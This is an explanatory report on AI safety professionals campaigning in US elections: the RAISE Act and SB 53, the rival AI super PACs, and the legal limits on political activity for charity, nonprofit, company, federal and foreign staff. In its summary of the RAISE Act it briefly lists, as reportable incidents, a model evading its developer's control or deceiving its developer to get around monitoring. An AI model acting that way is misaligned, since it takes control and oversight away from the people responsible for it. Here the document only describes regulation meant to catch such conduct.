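# AI safety professionals in electoral politics: campaigning for candidates and the neutrality of their employers

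## Who takes part, for whom they work, and how AI became an election issue

AI safety professionals are paid to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through technical research, policy work or advocacy. These harms include cyberattacks and biological weapons developed with an AI model's help, and AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Since 2022, some of these professionals have also taken part in elections, mostly in the United States. They donate to, canvass for and endorse candidates, and fund political committees. Many work for organisations that cannot legally take sides in elections, or that are useful only as long as both Republicans and Democrats trust them. Employees therefore have to decide whether and how to take part, and employers have to decide how much of this activity their organisation can tolerate.

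### Five kinds of employer

Charities and evaluators do much of the research. US charities are called 501(c)(3)s, after the section of the tax code that exempts them from tax. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the charities may not support or oppose any candidate. Two examples are the Center for AI Safety, which does research and public education, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator like METR needs AI companies to give it access to their models and everyone else to believe its results.

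Most advocacy groups are 501(c)(4) social-welfare nonprofits, which lobby for laws, may do some electoral work and need not name their donors publicly. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety and policy teams, whose members sometimes want stricter rules than their employer does. Government bodies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which test models on the public's behalf. AI safety professionals also work at think tanks and through fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, places people with technical knowledge in federal agencies and congressional offices, where they may work for a member of either party.

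These kinds of employer overlap. Most American think tanks are 501(c)(3) charities, and a charity may have a 501(c)(4) sister organisation with nearly the same name. This report groups employers more by what they have to lose than by their tax status. A fellowship programme that one party comes to distrust, for example, loses half of its placements regardless of its tax status.

### Three meanings of neutrality

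People in these workplaces use "neutral" for three different things, and arguments about who may do what often slide from one to another.

It can mean a legal ban. A 501(c)(3) that endorses a candidate breaks the law however good its reasons. The ban binds the organisation, though, and leaves its staff free to act in a personal capacity, that is, for themselves and not for the employer. (Civil servants are a harder case, because some restrictions apply to them as individuals.)

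Employer neutrality can also mean a policy that an institution has chosen. A think tank that forbids its senior staff to donate to candidates goes further than tax law requires, usually because it wants whoever wins to listen to it. The term covers both the legal ban and the chosen policy, since each is a commitment of the organisation.

Neutrality can also mean a person's own restraint. A researcher may stay out of a race even when the law and her employer would let her take part, so that a congressional aide from the other party will keep taking her calls.

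Employees' political activity can differ a good deal from their company's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants lighter regulation of AI (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). Yet the head of the rival network told CNBC that OpenAI employees had donated to his side (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

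### Campaign money, and why primaries matter

Hard money is a donation made directly to a candidate's campaign. The law caps it, and the campaign has to report it publicly.

A super PAC (political action committee) can take unlimited sums from individuals, unions and corporations, as Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* explains. It must disclose its donors. It can also spend without limit, but it may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. In practice it buys its own advertisements for or against candidates, known in election law as independent expenditures.

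A 501(c)(4) can weaken that disclosure. If donors give to the nonprofit and it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit, and the original donors may stay unnamed. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the safety side for this. Of the three AI-focused 501(c)(4) groups it compared, only Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards, was then passing money to super PACs. The other two were closer to the industry and to the Trump administration.

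Much of this money goes into primaries, the elections in which a party's voters choose its candidate. In a safe seat, one party wins nearly every November, so its primary usually decides who takes the seat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) noted that most of the 2026 races in which crypto and AI companies spent were for safe seats, though most of the money went to competitive races. New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is one of the safest seats for Democrats. California instead puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the November election, so two Democrats can face each other there.

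### Two legislators and their laws

Congress had passed no general law on the most powerful AI models when state legislators took up the issue. Two of those legislators then ran for Congress, and many AI safety professionals saw their campaigns as the obvious ones to help.

Alex Bores, a Democrat, has served in the New York State Assembly since 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and once worked as a data scientist at the software company Palantir. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. In 2026 Bores ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th district and lost to Micah Lasher.

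The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is milder than the bill Bores first got through the legislature. It applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

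A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. "Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

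- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The company must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. An evaluator's employee who canvassed for Bores was supporting the sponsor of a law that requires companies to report publicly on work like her employer's. This is not improper, but an opponent could use it to question the employer's neutrality.

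Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally every three months, unless they agree with the office on another schedule. The law gives private citizens no right to sue, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

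The original bill required companies to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to review them every year, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the reductions. The final version also uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which developers count as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's statute.

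Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote that statute. His Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first US state law on frontier developers. It likewise requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Wiener bill. In November 2026 Wiener defeated another Democrat, Connie Chan, for Nancy Pelosi's old seat in Congress, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

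### The political groups

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Both had held senior roles in Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* identifies Fairshake as the model for the new network. Leading the Future spends through separate super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

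The group says its mission is to keep the United States the world leader in AI. In its launch statement, which appears in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), it promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or keep AI's benefits from people. Its main goal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), is to elect candidates of both parties who support a federal AI policy, so that companies do not face different rules in every state.

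Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws in principle and points out that it supports the RAISE Act as signed. The group still spent millions against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version of the act, according to CNBC. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety professionals write, argues that the group opposed him for supporting AI safety and kept that reason out of its advertisements because voters would dislike it.

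Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future and support more regulation. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), and three super PACs are tied to it. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan and has given money to the other two.

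*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* (danieleth) quotes Stewart and Carson at Public First's launch. Stewart spoke of "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created", and Carson of guarding against risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity. Anthropic (2026) gave a more specific list of policies when it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. According to that list, the group wants AI companies to be open about how they manage risk. It also wants a strong federal framework, and opposes any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. It favours export controls on AI chips and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both networks therefore say they want a national standard, but they differ over how strict it should be and what happens to state laws in the meantime.

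Citation Needed, White's publication, calls Anthropic the network's chief funder and notes that critics think the company is promoting rules that would help its own business. Anthropic replies that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It gave a second $20 million in July 2026 and stated that neither gift may go towards electing any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). This condition does not cover its employees' own money, and a few employees have given between $1,000 and $100,000 to Defending Our Values PAC.

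The Guardrails Alliance is a younger and smaller super PAC, further to the left. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 with about $5 million from tech employees, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). On its website, it describes itself as "not anti-technology" and lists three tasks: publishing the names of the donors and politicians behind deregulation, supporting candidates who will pass meaningful AI safety rules, and building a coalition of workers, parents and advocates. Its members include AI safety researchers, union members worried about their jobs, and progressives who have long fought corporate power. Gage groups it with the "AI populists" and treats AI safety as a separate faction. A safety researcher who gives to the Guardrails Alliance is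 therefore also funding a broader campaign against the technology industry's political power, whether or not she supports that campaign.

### From Oregon to the 2026 midterms

- May 2022: Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention, runs in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- November 2024: Fairshake completes an election cycle in which it has backed pro-crypto candidates of both parties.
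- June 2025: the New York legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches, with an eye on the 2026 midterms, as Fortune (2025) reports.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Bores announces his run for Congress.
- Late 2025: Carson and Stewart launch Public First.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, having secured a promise of amendments.
- 12 February 2026: Anthropic announces its first gift to Public First Action.
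- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments, a date that the law firm Wiley gives in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- 18 June 2026: the Guardrails Alliance launches and buys its first advertisements, in support of Bores, as Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reports.
- 23 June 2026: Democrats in New York's 12th district vote in their primary.
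- 7 October 2026: the Guardrails Alliance opens a campaign against AI-backed Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.
- 3 November 2026: the country votes in the midterm elections. By now many voters know AI as a local matter as well as a national one, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, names opposition to data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, as an issue in key races.

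## What the law and the job allow

Several bodies of law apply to an AI safety professional who wants to help a candidate, and one may prohibit what another allows. Tax law governs charities and social-welfare groups. Election law, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers for congressional and presidential races, governs donations and the use of any employer's resources. Separate rules apply to government staff and foreign nationals. State employment law determines whether an employer may punish someone for doing what all the other rules allow. The employer's legal form determines the answer in most cases, so it is the first thing to check.

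### Charities and their staff

The ban on campaigning by 501(c)(3)s applies to every race, from Congress to a town council, and to any amount of campaigning. A charity also may not give to a candidate, a party or a PAC, or run its own PAC, according to the Internal Revenue Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Ban on Political Campaign Intervention*. It may give to a committee that supports or opposes a ballot measure, but it must count the gift as lobbying. A charity that breaks the ban can lose its tax exemption and owe an excise tax on the money it spent.

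It is often hard to tell when staff are acting in a personal capacity. The most detailed official guidance is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007), which works through 21 invented situations. Four of them concern leaders who endorse a candidate:

- A hospital's chief executive appears, with job title, in a newspaper advertisement that a campaign has paid for. A note in the advertisement explains that titles are there for identification only. The hospital has not intervened in the campaign.
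- A well-known minister endorses a candidate at a press conference in the candidate's headquarters, and the local paper names his church on its front page. The church has not intervened.
- A university president endorses a candidate in his regular column in the alumni newsletter, calls it a personal opinion, and pays that column's share of the printing costs. The university has intervened.
- The chairman of a conservation charity ends his remarks at a regular meeting by telling members to vote for a candidate. The charity has intervened.

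These cases turned on whether the leaders spoke through their organisations, not on their rank or fame. The president and the chairman put their organisations in violation by speaking in an official publication and at an official meeting, and the president's money did not change that. The director of a charity that tests AI models could therefore have endorsed Alex Bores at a press conference in his campaign office, but not in the charity's newsletter or from the stage at its annual workshop. The IRS warns that each example involves only one kind of activity and that a combination may lead to a different result.

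The risk is lower for junior staff, though not zero. Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta's *Political Activities of Nonprofit Board Members, Employees and Volunteers* (2026), a legal guide for Georgia nonprofits, gives the example of a volunteer coordinator who posts about candidates on the same personal Instagram page where he promotes his employer's events. His posts are unlikely to cause trouble, because the page is his own and he isn't seen as a spokesman. The risk is greater for an executive director who wears her clinic's nametag to a political fundraiser, even if she bought the ticket herself and went in her free time. The *Journal of Accountancy* notes that a charity may sometimes be held responsible for the political activity of people who are neither officers nor directors.

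Advisers differ on how much legal protection a disclaimer gives. Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta treats the "identification purposes only" line as what makes a board chair's endorsement safe. The minister in the IRS example gave no disclaimer, and his church still broke no rule. *Election Activities of Individuals Associated with 501(c)(3) Organizations* (2022), a fact sheet from Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy, recommends disclaimers but says one probably would not help in an audit if the activity itself was partisan. A disclaimer is probably best seen as an easy precaution for an endorsement that is otherwise personal, but it cannot make up for using the charity's platform.

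Charity staff get into trouble more often for using their employer's resources than for making speeches. According to Alliance for Justice, they may campaign outside working hours or on leave, but they may not use the charity's phones, premises, distribution lists or email accounts, and any hour the charity pays for also counts as its resource. Even unpaid leave can be a problem if the charity stretches its normal policy to let people work for some campaigns and not others. In one of Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta's examples, an employee running for the state senate holds meetings of his campaign team in the office after hours. If the chief executive knows and does not stop him, the charity has broken the ban on taking part in campaigns. By the same reasoning, a research director who sees a candidate's fundraising link in the charity's chat system should take it down.

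A charity can also intervene in a campaign through its ordinary policy work, without naming a candidate. In another of the IRS situations, an executive director gives a dinner speech about transport a month before an election. She names no candidate but tells guests to remember the need for mass transit when they vote for their state senator. Her organisation has intervened because transit is the issue that divides the two candidates. Much depends on timing and past practice. A university may run an advertisement shortly before a senator's primary urging him to vote for a named education bill, if the vote is imminent and education has not been an issue between him and his rivals. But an education charity would be intervening if it began advertising about a governor's underfunded schools just before the election, with no vote due and no history of similar advertisements, while the governor's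 opponent was campaigning on school funding.

AI regulation was a campaign issue in New York's 12th district in June 2026. A charity that bought its first advertisements praising the RAISE Act that month, with no vote pending, would have resembled the governor's critic. It would have been far easier to defend a charity that had published on the act regularly since 2025 and continued to do so without mentioning Bores or the election.

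Conferences raise a similar problem, because the legislators who know most about AI are sometimes candidates. The IRS lets a charity invite a candidate as an expert or office-holder if it chooses the speaker only for that reason and nobody mentions the campaign. Pro Bono Partnership of Atlanta is more cautious. It thinks a charity is probably breaking the rules if, a month before a mayoral election, it features a candidate who has long championed its cause, even if he never mentions his campaign. It is safer to invite him after the election, or to offer every candidate the same slot and ask a broad range of questions.

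### The ban after the church lawsuit

A lawsuit by churches has drawn new attention to the campaign ban, often called the Johnson Amendment. So far the lawsuit has not changed how the ban applies to AI safety charities.

In August 2024 two churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS, arguing that the ban violates their freedom of speech and religion. The government at first defended the ban, but under the Trump administration it joined the plaintiffs in asking the court to stop the IRS from enforcing it against the two churches. On 31 March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case because federal law forbids most suits that would restrain the collection of a tax (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*, 2026). The judge did not rule on the constitutional argument.

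The plaintiffs appealed. In September the Justice Department told the appeals court that it largely agrees with them, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). Da Silva, writing for the lead plaintiff in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case* (2026), says the court has to decide whether the judge should have dismissed the case, not whether the ban is constitutional.

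The Treasury has promised guidance for religious organisations on communications inside a house of worship, such as those between a church and its congregation in connection with services. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) reports that the guidance was still on the list of projects for the year to September 2027. An exception for sermons would not help a research institute, and the Justice Department's argument that courts should stay out of church affairs does not apply to secular charities.

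The Supreme Court or Congress could make a wider change. The Court has never considered a free-speech challenge to the campaign ban. In 1983 it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying, reasoning that Congress had merely declined to subsidise their speech, and defenders of the campaign ban rely on that decision. The Free Speech Fairness Act, which members of Congress have introduced several times without success, would let 501(c)(3)s, not just churches, make campaign statements in the ordinary course of their work if the cost was trivial.

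Enforcement is rare. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 205 charities that the IRS investigated for campaign activity in fiscal years 2010 to 2017, or about 26 a year. Even a small breach is risky for AI safety charities, though, because they now have well-funded opponents with a reason to report them, and a charity's donors lose their tax deduction if it loses its exemption.

### 501(c)(4) groups

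A social-welfare group cannot make electoral work its primary activity. It may lobby without limit, and the IRS does not count lobbying on the group's issues as campaign work. So a group such as Public First Action can spend most of its budget on lobbying and some on elections.

The exact limit on campaign work by 501(c)(4) groups is unclear, because neither the tax code nor Treasury regulations give a percentage. The statute requires these groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but under Treasury regulations the word means "primarily", as Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* explains. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, infer from IRS guidance and past practice that campaign work should stay below 40% of a year's spending. Under a looser reading, which Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark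 Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)* criticizes, it can reach 49%. For a group that spends $10 million a year, the two readings differ by $900,000 in campaign spending.

The test is now in doubt. On 30 September 2025 a federal court in Washington held that the IRS's case-by-case approach was unconstitutionally vague as applied to Freedom Path, a group whose application for 501(c)(4) status the agency had denied. The court left the general framework standing. It could not send the application back for a better rule because Congress has used spending laws to stop the IRS from writing one, according to KPMG (2025), so it asked both sides to propose a clearer test. At a hearing on 12 May 2026 the government argued against any bright line, according to Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al*. Campaign Legal Center wants the court to take "exclusively" literally, which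 would push election spending into political organisations that have to name their donors. If that view won, the AI groups on both sides would have to change their business model. A cautious group stays well under 40% until the courts settle the matter.

Within its share, the group can announce an endorsement on its own website, although it may owe tax on the cost, as Alliance for Justice's *Influencing Public Policy in the Digital Age* (2024) explains. The tax applies to the group's political spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller, so a group without investments usually owes little. The group can also pay for independent advertisements but, like other corporations, may not give money or services to a federal candidate.

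An employee of a 501(c)(4) may knock on doors for a candidate during paid hours if the group runs its own canvass, independently of the campaign. If she spends paid hours working at the candidate's headquarters, the group has made an illegal corporate contribution. She may do either on her own time. She needs more care if she also works on the group's advertisements for the same race, because using campaign plans she heard as a volunteer can make those advertisements coordinated rather than independent. If a sister charity pays part of her salary or owns her laptop, the ban on campaigning by charities applies to those hours and that laptop.

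### Companies

Federal law forbids companies from contributing to candidates for Congress, but their employees may volunteer as much as they like and give their own money. Unpaid work does not count as a contribution, however valuable it is, so a machine-learning engineer can build a candidate's voter database in the evenings and the campaign does not have to report the value of her time.

If an engineer campaigns during paid work hours, her company may be making a contribution to the campaign. Under FEC regulations, it is not a contribution if she uses vacation time or makes up the hours within a reasonable time.

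Section 114.9 of the FEC's regulations lets employees make "occasional, isolated, or incidental" use of a company's facilities for their own volunteering. Up to one hour a week or four hours a month qualifies automatically. Online activity, including email, may take longer if the employee still gets her normal work done, adds nothing to the company's costs and is not coerced. A company may set stricter rules, such as a ban on political email, but it may not open its facilities only to supporters of one candidate.

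These rules also cover charities, since most are corporations, but they don't protect a charity's staff under tax law. Even a two-line email that would be lawful at an AI company can breach tax law at the charity that evaluates the company's models.

A company may not obtain political donations or fundraising help by threatening anyone's job or pay, and it may not reimburse a donation through a bonus or an expense claim, since that would hide the real donor. If the company has its own PAC, anyone asking employees to give to it must tell them that they may refuse without reprisal. An executive who orders an assistant to organise a fundraiser in working hours is using company resources, and the company generally breaks the law unless someone pays it for them in advance. An invitation to donate is not pressure between colleagues of equal rank, but an employee may reasonably hear a threat when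 it comes from the manager who writes their performance reviews. An investigator would look at what the manager said and what happened to those who declined.

Many AI companies and some safety researchers also do contract work for the government. Federal contractors may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs in federal elections. A contractor's employees may still give their own money, but a researcher who personally holds a consulting contract with a federal agency may not give until the contract ends.

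### Government staff and fellows

The Hatch Act restricts political activity by employees of the federal executive branch. Most of them, including most staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department, may donate to a candidate, join a campaign and canvass at weekends. The act contains a few bans that matter most here:

- They may not engage in political activity on duty, in a federal building or with government equipment. Working from home counts as being on duty, so a partisan post from a personal phone at eleven on a Tuesday morning can be a violation.
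- They may not use their official title or authority in a campaign.
- They may not ask for or collect political donations at any time, on any device, apart from a narrow exception for some union members.
- They may not run for office in a partisan election.

Some federal employees face tighter limits. Career members of the Senior Executive Service and staff of agencies such as the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency may donate and state their opinions, but they may not canvass or otherwise work for a partisan campaign. An AI specialist who moves from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency can therefore no longer canvass for a partisan candidate, even on weekends. Penalties for violating the Hatch Act run from a reprimand to dismissal and a ban of up to five years on federal employment.

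The Hatch Act does not cover congressional staff. House and Senate ethics rules let them campaign on their own time, outside congressional offices and without official equipment. They may not donate to the member who employs them or ask other congressional employees for donations. In the Senate, only the few aides a senator has designated may raise or handle campaign money.

Fellows with outside funding must follow the rules of both the office where they work and the organisation that funds them. An agency that borrows someone from a nonprofit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act must treat that person as its own employee under the Hatch Act. A fellow who works full-time in a Senate office for more than ninety days a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a charity pays the stipend, the fellow's working time also counts as the charity's resource. A fellow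 in a congressional office who drafts campaign material at her desk could therefore break the ethics rules and create a tax problem for the programme that placed her.

Britain restricts senior officials more than the United States does, and charities about as much. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code bars those in the senior grades from national politics, including canvassing for a parliamentary candidate and speaking publicly on matters of national political controversy. Many junior staff need permission to take part. Charities in England and Wales may campaign for a policy that serves their purposes, even if a party also supports it, but may not support a party or candidate. Their staff may support one in a personal capacity, as in the United States.

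### People without US citizenship

AI safety researchers come from many countries, and the rule they most need to know is the ban on foreign money. Foreign nationals may not donate to a candidate, party, PAC or super PAC in any federal, state or local election, or spend money independently to help a candidate. The ban applies to people on student or work visas, however long they have paid US taxes. Lawful permanent residents (green card holders) are exempt and may donate like citizens.

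In *Bluman v. FEC*, two foreign nationals living in the United States on temporary visas challenged the ban. One was a lawyer who wanted to donate to candidates, print flyers supporting President Obama, and hand them out in Central Park. A federal court upheld the ban in 2011, reasoning that the country may exclude foreign citizens from its self-government. The judges noted that the ban does not stop foreign nationals from speaking about issues. The Supreme Court affirmed without a hearing.

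Foreign nationals may do unpaid volunteer work for a campaign, such as canvassing, making phone calls and writing policy papers. They may not take part in its decisions about spending and strategy, or in similar decisions at a PAC, company or nonprofit. A Canadian policy director at a 501(c)(4) can brief colleagues on what a bill would do, but should leave the room when they choose which candidates to support. The difference between permitted and banned activity can be small, as with the flyers in *Bluman*. Handing out the campaign's own leaflets is volunteering, but paying a print shop for more of them is a banned expenditure.

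The ban also applies to American colleagues, because nobody may knowingly ask a foreign national for a political donation. "Knowingly" includes being aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to see a substantial probability that the person asked is a foreign national. Someone who sends an appeal to the whole staff of an AI laboratory, knowing that many of them are on visas, comes close to breaking this rule.

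### Whether an employer may punish lawful activity

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that no statute forbids. The two states where much of the AI industry works have statutes that forbid dismissing employees for some kinds of political activity.

California law broadly protects employees' political activity. Under section 1101 of the Labor Code, an employer may not adopt a rule that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or that controls or directs their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them follow, or refrain from following, a political course. Neither section has an exception for employers who want to look neutral. A Berkeley charity that told its researchers to stop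 donating to candidates would risk a lawsuit. It could still forbid them to campaign during working hours or on its email system, and federal tax law requires it to keep its resources out of campaigns.

New York's section 201-d has more conditions. It protects running for office, campaigning for a candidate and taking part in fundraising, but only outside working hours, off the employer's premises and without the employer's equipment. The definition does not mention donations, so a donor would have to argue that giving counts as taking part in fundraising. The section also does not protect activity that creates a material conflict with the employer's trade secrets, proprietary information or other business interests. An AI company could argue that an engineer created such a conflict by canvassing for the sponsor of a law that regulates the company. But if supporting any candidate whose policies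 might cost the employer money counted as a conflict, little of the protection would remain.

Elsewhere, employees have weaker protection, and it varies by state. Colorado protects most lawful activity outside work, with an exception for conflicts of interest. Washington, D.C., where many think tanks are based, bans discrimination based on political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a party. That gives employees little protection in a primary, where a think tank could object to an employee's support for one Democrat over another. In many states, a private employer can legally fire a researcher for canvassing on a weekend.

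### Five people and four acts

Suppose five people want to help the same candidate in a Democratic primary for Congress. Each wants to donate $3,500, the most an individual could give a federal candidate per election in 2025 and 2026. Each also wants to canvass for the campaign on a Saturday, sign an endorsement that names their job, and email colleagues a fundraising link from a work account. One of the five is a foreign researcher who is in the United States on a work visa and works at an AI company. The other four are US citizens. None of the five personally has a contract with the government.

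| Person | Donate $3,500 | Canvass on Saturday | Sign an endorsement naming the job | Email a fundraising link from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity researcher | **Lawful** with her own money | **Lawful** in her own time, without charity materials | **Lawful** if the campaign publishes it and marks job titles as identification only | **Barred**: the account belongs to the charity |
| 501(c)(4) staffer | **Lawful** if the group does not reimburse her | **Lawful** if unpaid; **doubtful** if she also works on the group's advertisements in the race | **Lawful**; the group could endorse too | **Lawful** as incidental personal use if the group allows it; **barred** on a sister charity's account |
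| AI company engineer | **Lawful**, even if the company is a federal contractor | **Lawful** | **Lawful** as a personal statement, though company rules on its name may apply | **Lawful** if brief, voluntary and within company rules; **doubtful** from a manager to her team |
| Federal AI evaluator | **Lawful** | **Lawful** for most staff; **barred** for career senior executives | **Barred**: it uses an official title | **Barred**: it solicits money and uses government equipment |
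| Foreign researcher | **Barred** | **Lawful** if unpaid and without a part in campaign decisions | **Lawful** if she spends nothing on it; company rules may apply | **Doubtful**: volunteers may ask Americans for money, but not other foreign nationals |

The charity researcher can solve her one problem, the request for donations, by writing to friends from home, using a personal account and their personal addresses. The federal evaluator may not solicit donations even on her own laptop in her own time. The researcher may also sign the endorsement with her name, job title and employer. Doing the same could end the evaluator's career in government, although both may test the same models for the same dangers. The evaluator can still sign if she leaves out her job title and employer.

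The engineer's email poses no difficulty if she sends it to three friends she knows are citizens. Sending it to four hundred colleagues from thirty countries may break the rule against soliciting foreign nationals. If she works in New York, using a company account also means that section 201-d doesn't protect the email.

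## Deciding whether to go on the public record

A lawful donation can still lose the donor a job years later, because campaigns have to report who gave them money. The FEC publishes these reports in a free online database, searchable by name. An entry typically shows the donor's name, town, occupation and employer, with the date and the amount. Campaigns only have to name people who give more than $200 in an election cycle. But most online donors give through a platform, usually ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans, and the platforms report even small gifts. A $5 donation from someone's student days can turn up in a search decades later. Canvassing leaves no such entry. An endorsement or an angry post may be just as public, but a recruiter has to know where to look for it.

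Journalists already look into the politics of people in AI. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had sided with a competitor over their own leadership. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* totaled the donations of one company's investors. Fox News' *Anthropic's political footprint emerges after Trump blacklisting* named Anthropic employees who had once worked for Democratic politicians. Most of this coverage concerns companies, executives and policy staff. An ordinary researcher's donation records are more likely to come up when she applies for a federal government job than in the press.

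### Which federal jobs depend on loyalty

The fullest account of the risk is *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a 2025 guide on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. How much a donation matters depends mainly on the kind of job.

Most federal jobs that an AI researcher might want are in the civil service, whose roughly 2.4 million employees stay on when the presidency changes hands. Agencies are not allowed to choose civil servants by their politics, and traditionally they did not look at donations. According to the guide, the Trump administration puts far more weight on loyalty than its predecessors did, and some people speculate that it checks donations for some civil service jobs, which would be illegal.

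Political appointees carry out the president's agenda and leave with the administration. The guide counts roughly 4,000 of them: 1,300 confirmed by the Senate, 500 mostly in the White House, 750 senior executives and 1,500 in more junior policy posts. The White House's Presidential Personnel Office openly screens them for loyalty. It looks at party registration and public statements, but seems to give the most weight to donations. The number of such posts may be growing. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, reported that the administration had begun using another category, Schedule G, which is based on an executive order and does not yet appear in regulations.

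Schedule Policy/Career is a newer category for career staff whose work the administration considers policy-related. The guide expected it to cover about 50,000 posts. The order President Trump signed in June 2026 covered about 8,000, and agencies had a week to move people into the category (Wagner 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). These employees keep their jobs but lose most civil service protections, so a manager who dislikes their donation history can dismiss them much more easily.

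Courts still protect other career staff. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the administration's practice of firing career employees on the president's constitutional authority alone, as Wagner's later report *Judge* (2026) describes. The ruling helps people who already have federal jobs but does little for applicants, who will probably never learn why an agency chose somebody else.

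### How much a donation seems to cost

The figures in the guide are informal estimates from interviews. Its author, who claims no expertise in policy, talked to about seven people who work in the field and showed some of them the draft. Reviewers disagreed, more than once over whether the bar for an item was too high or too low. Nobody has compared the applications of donors and non-donors.

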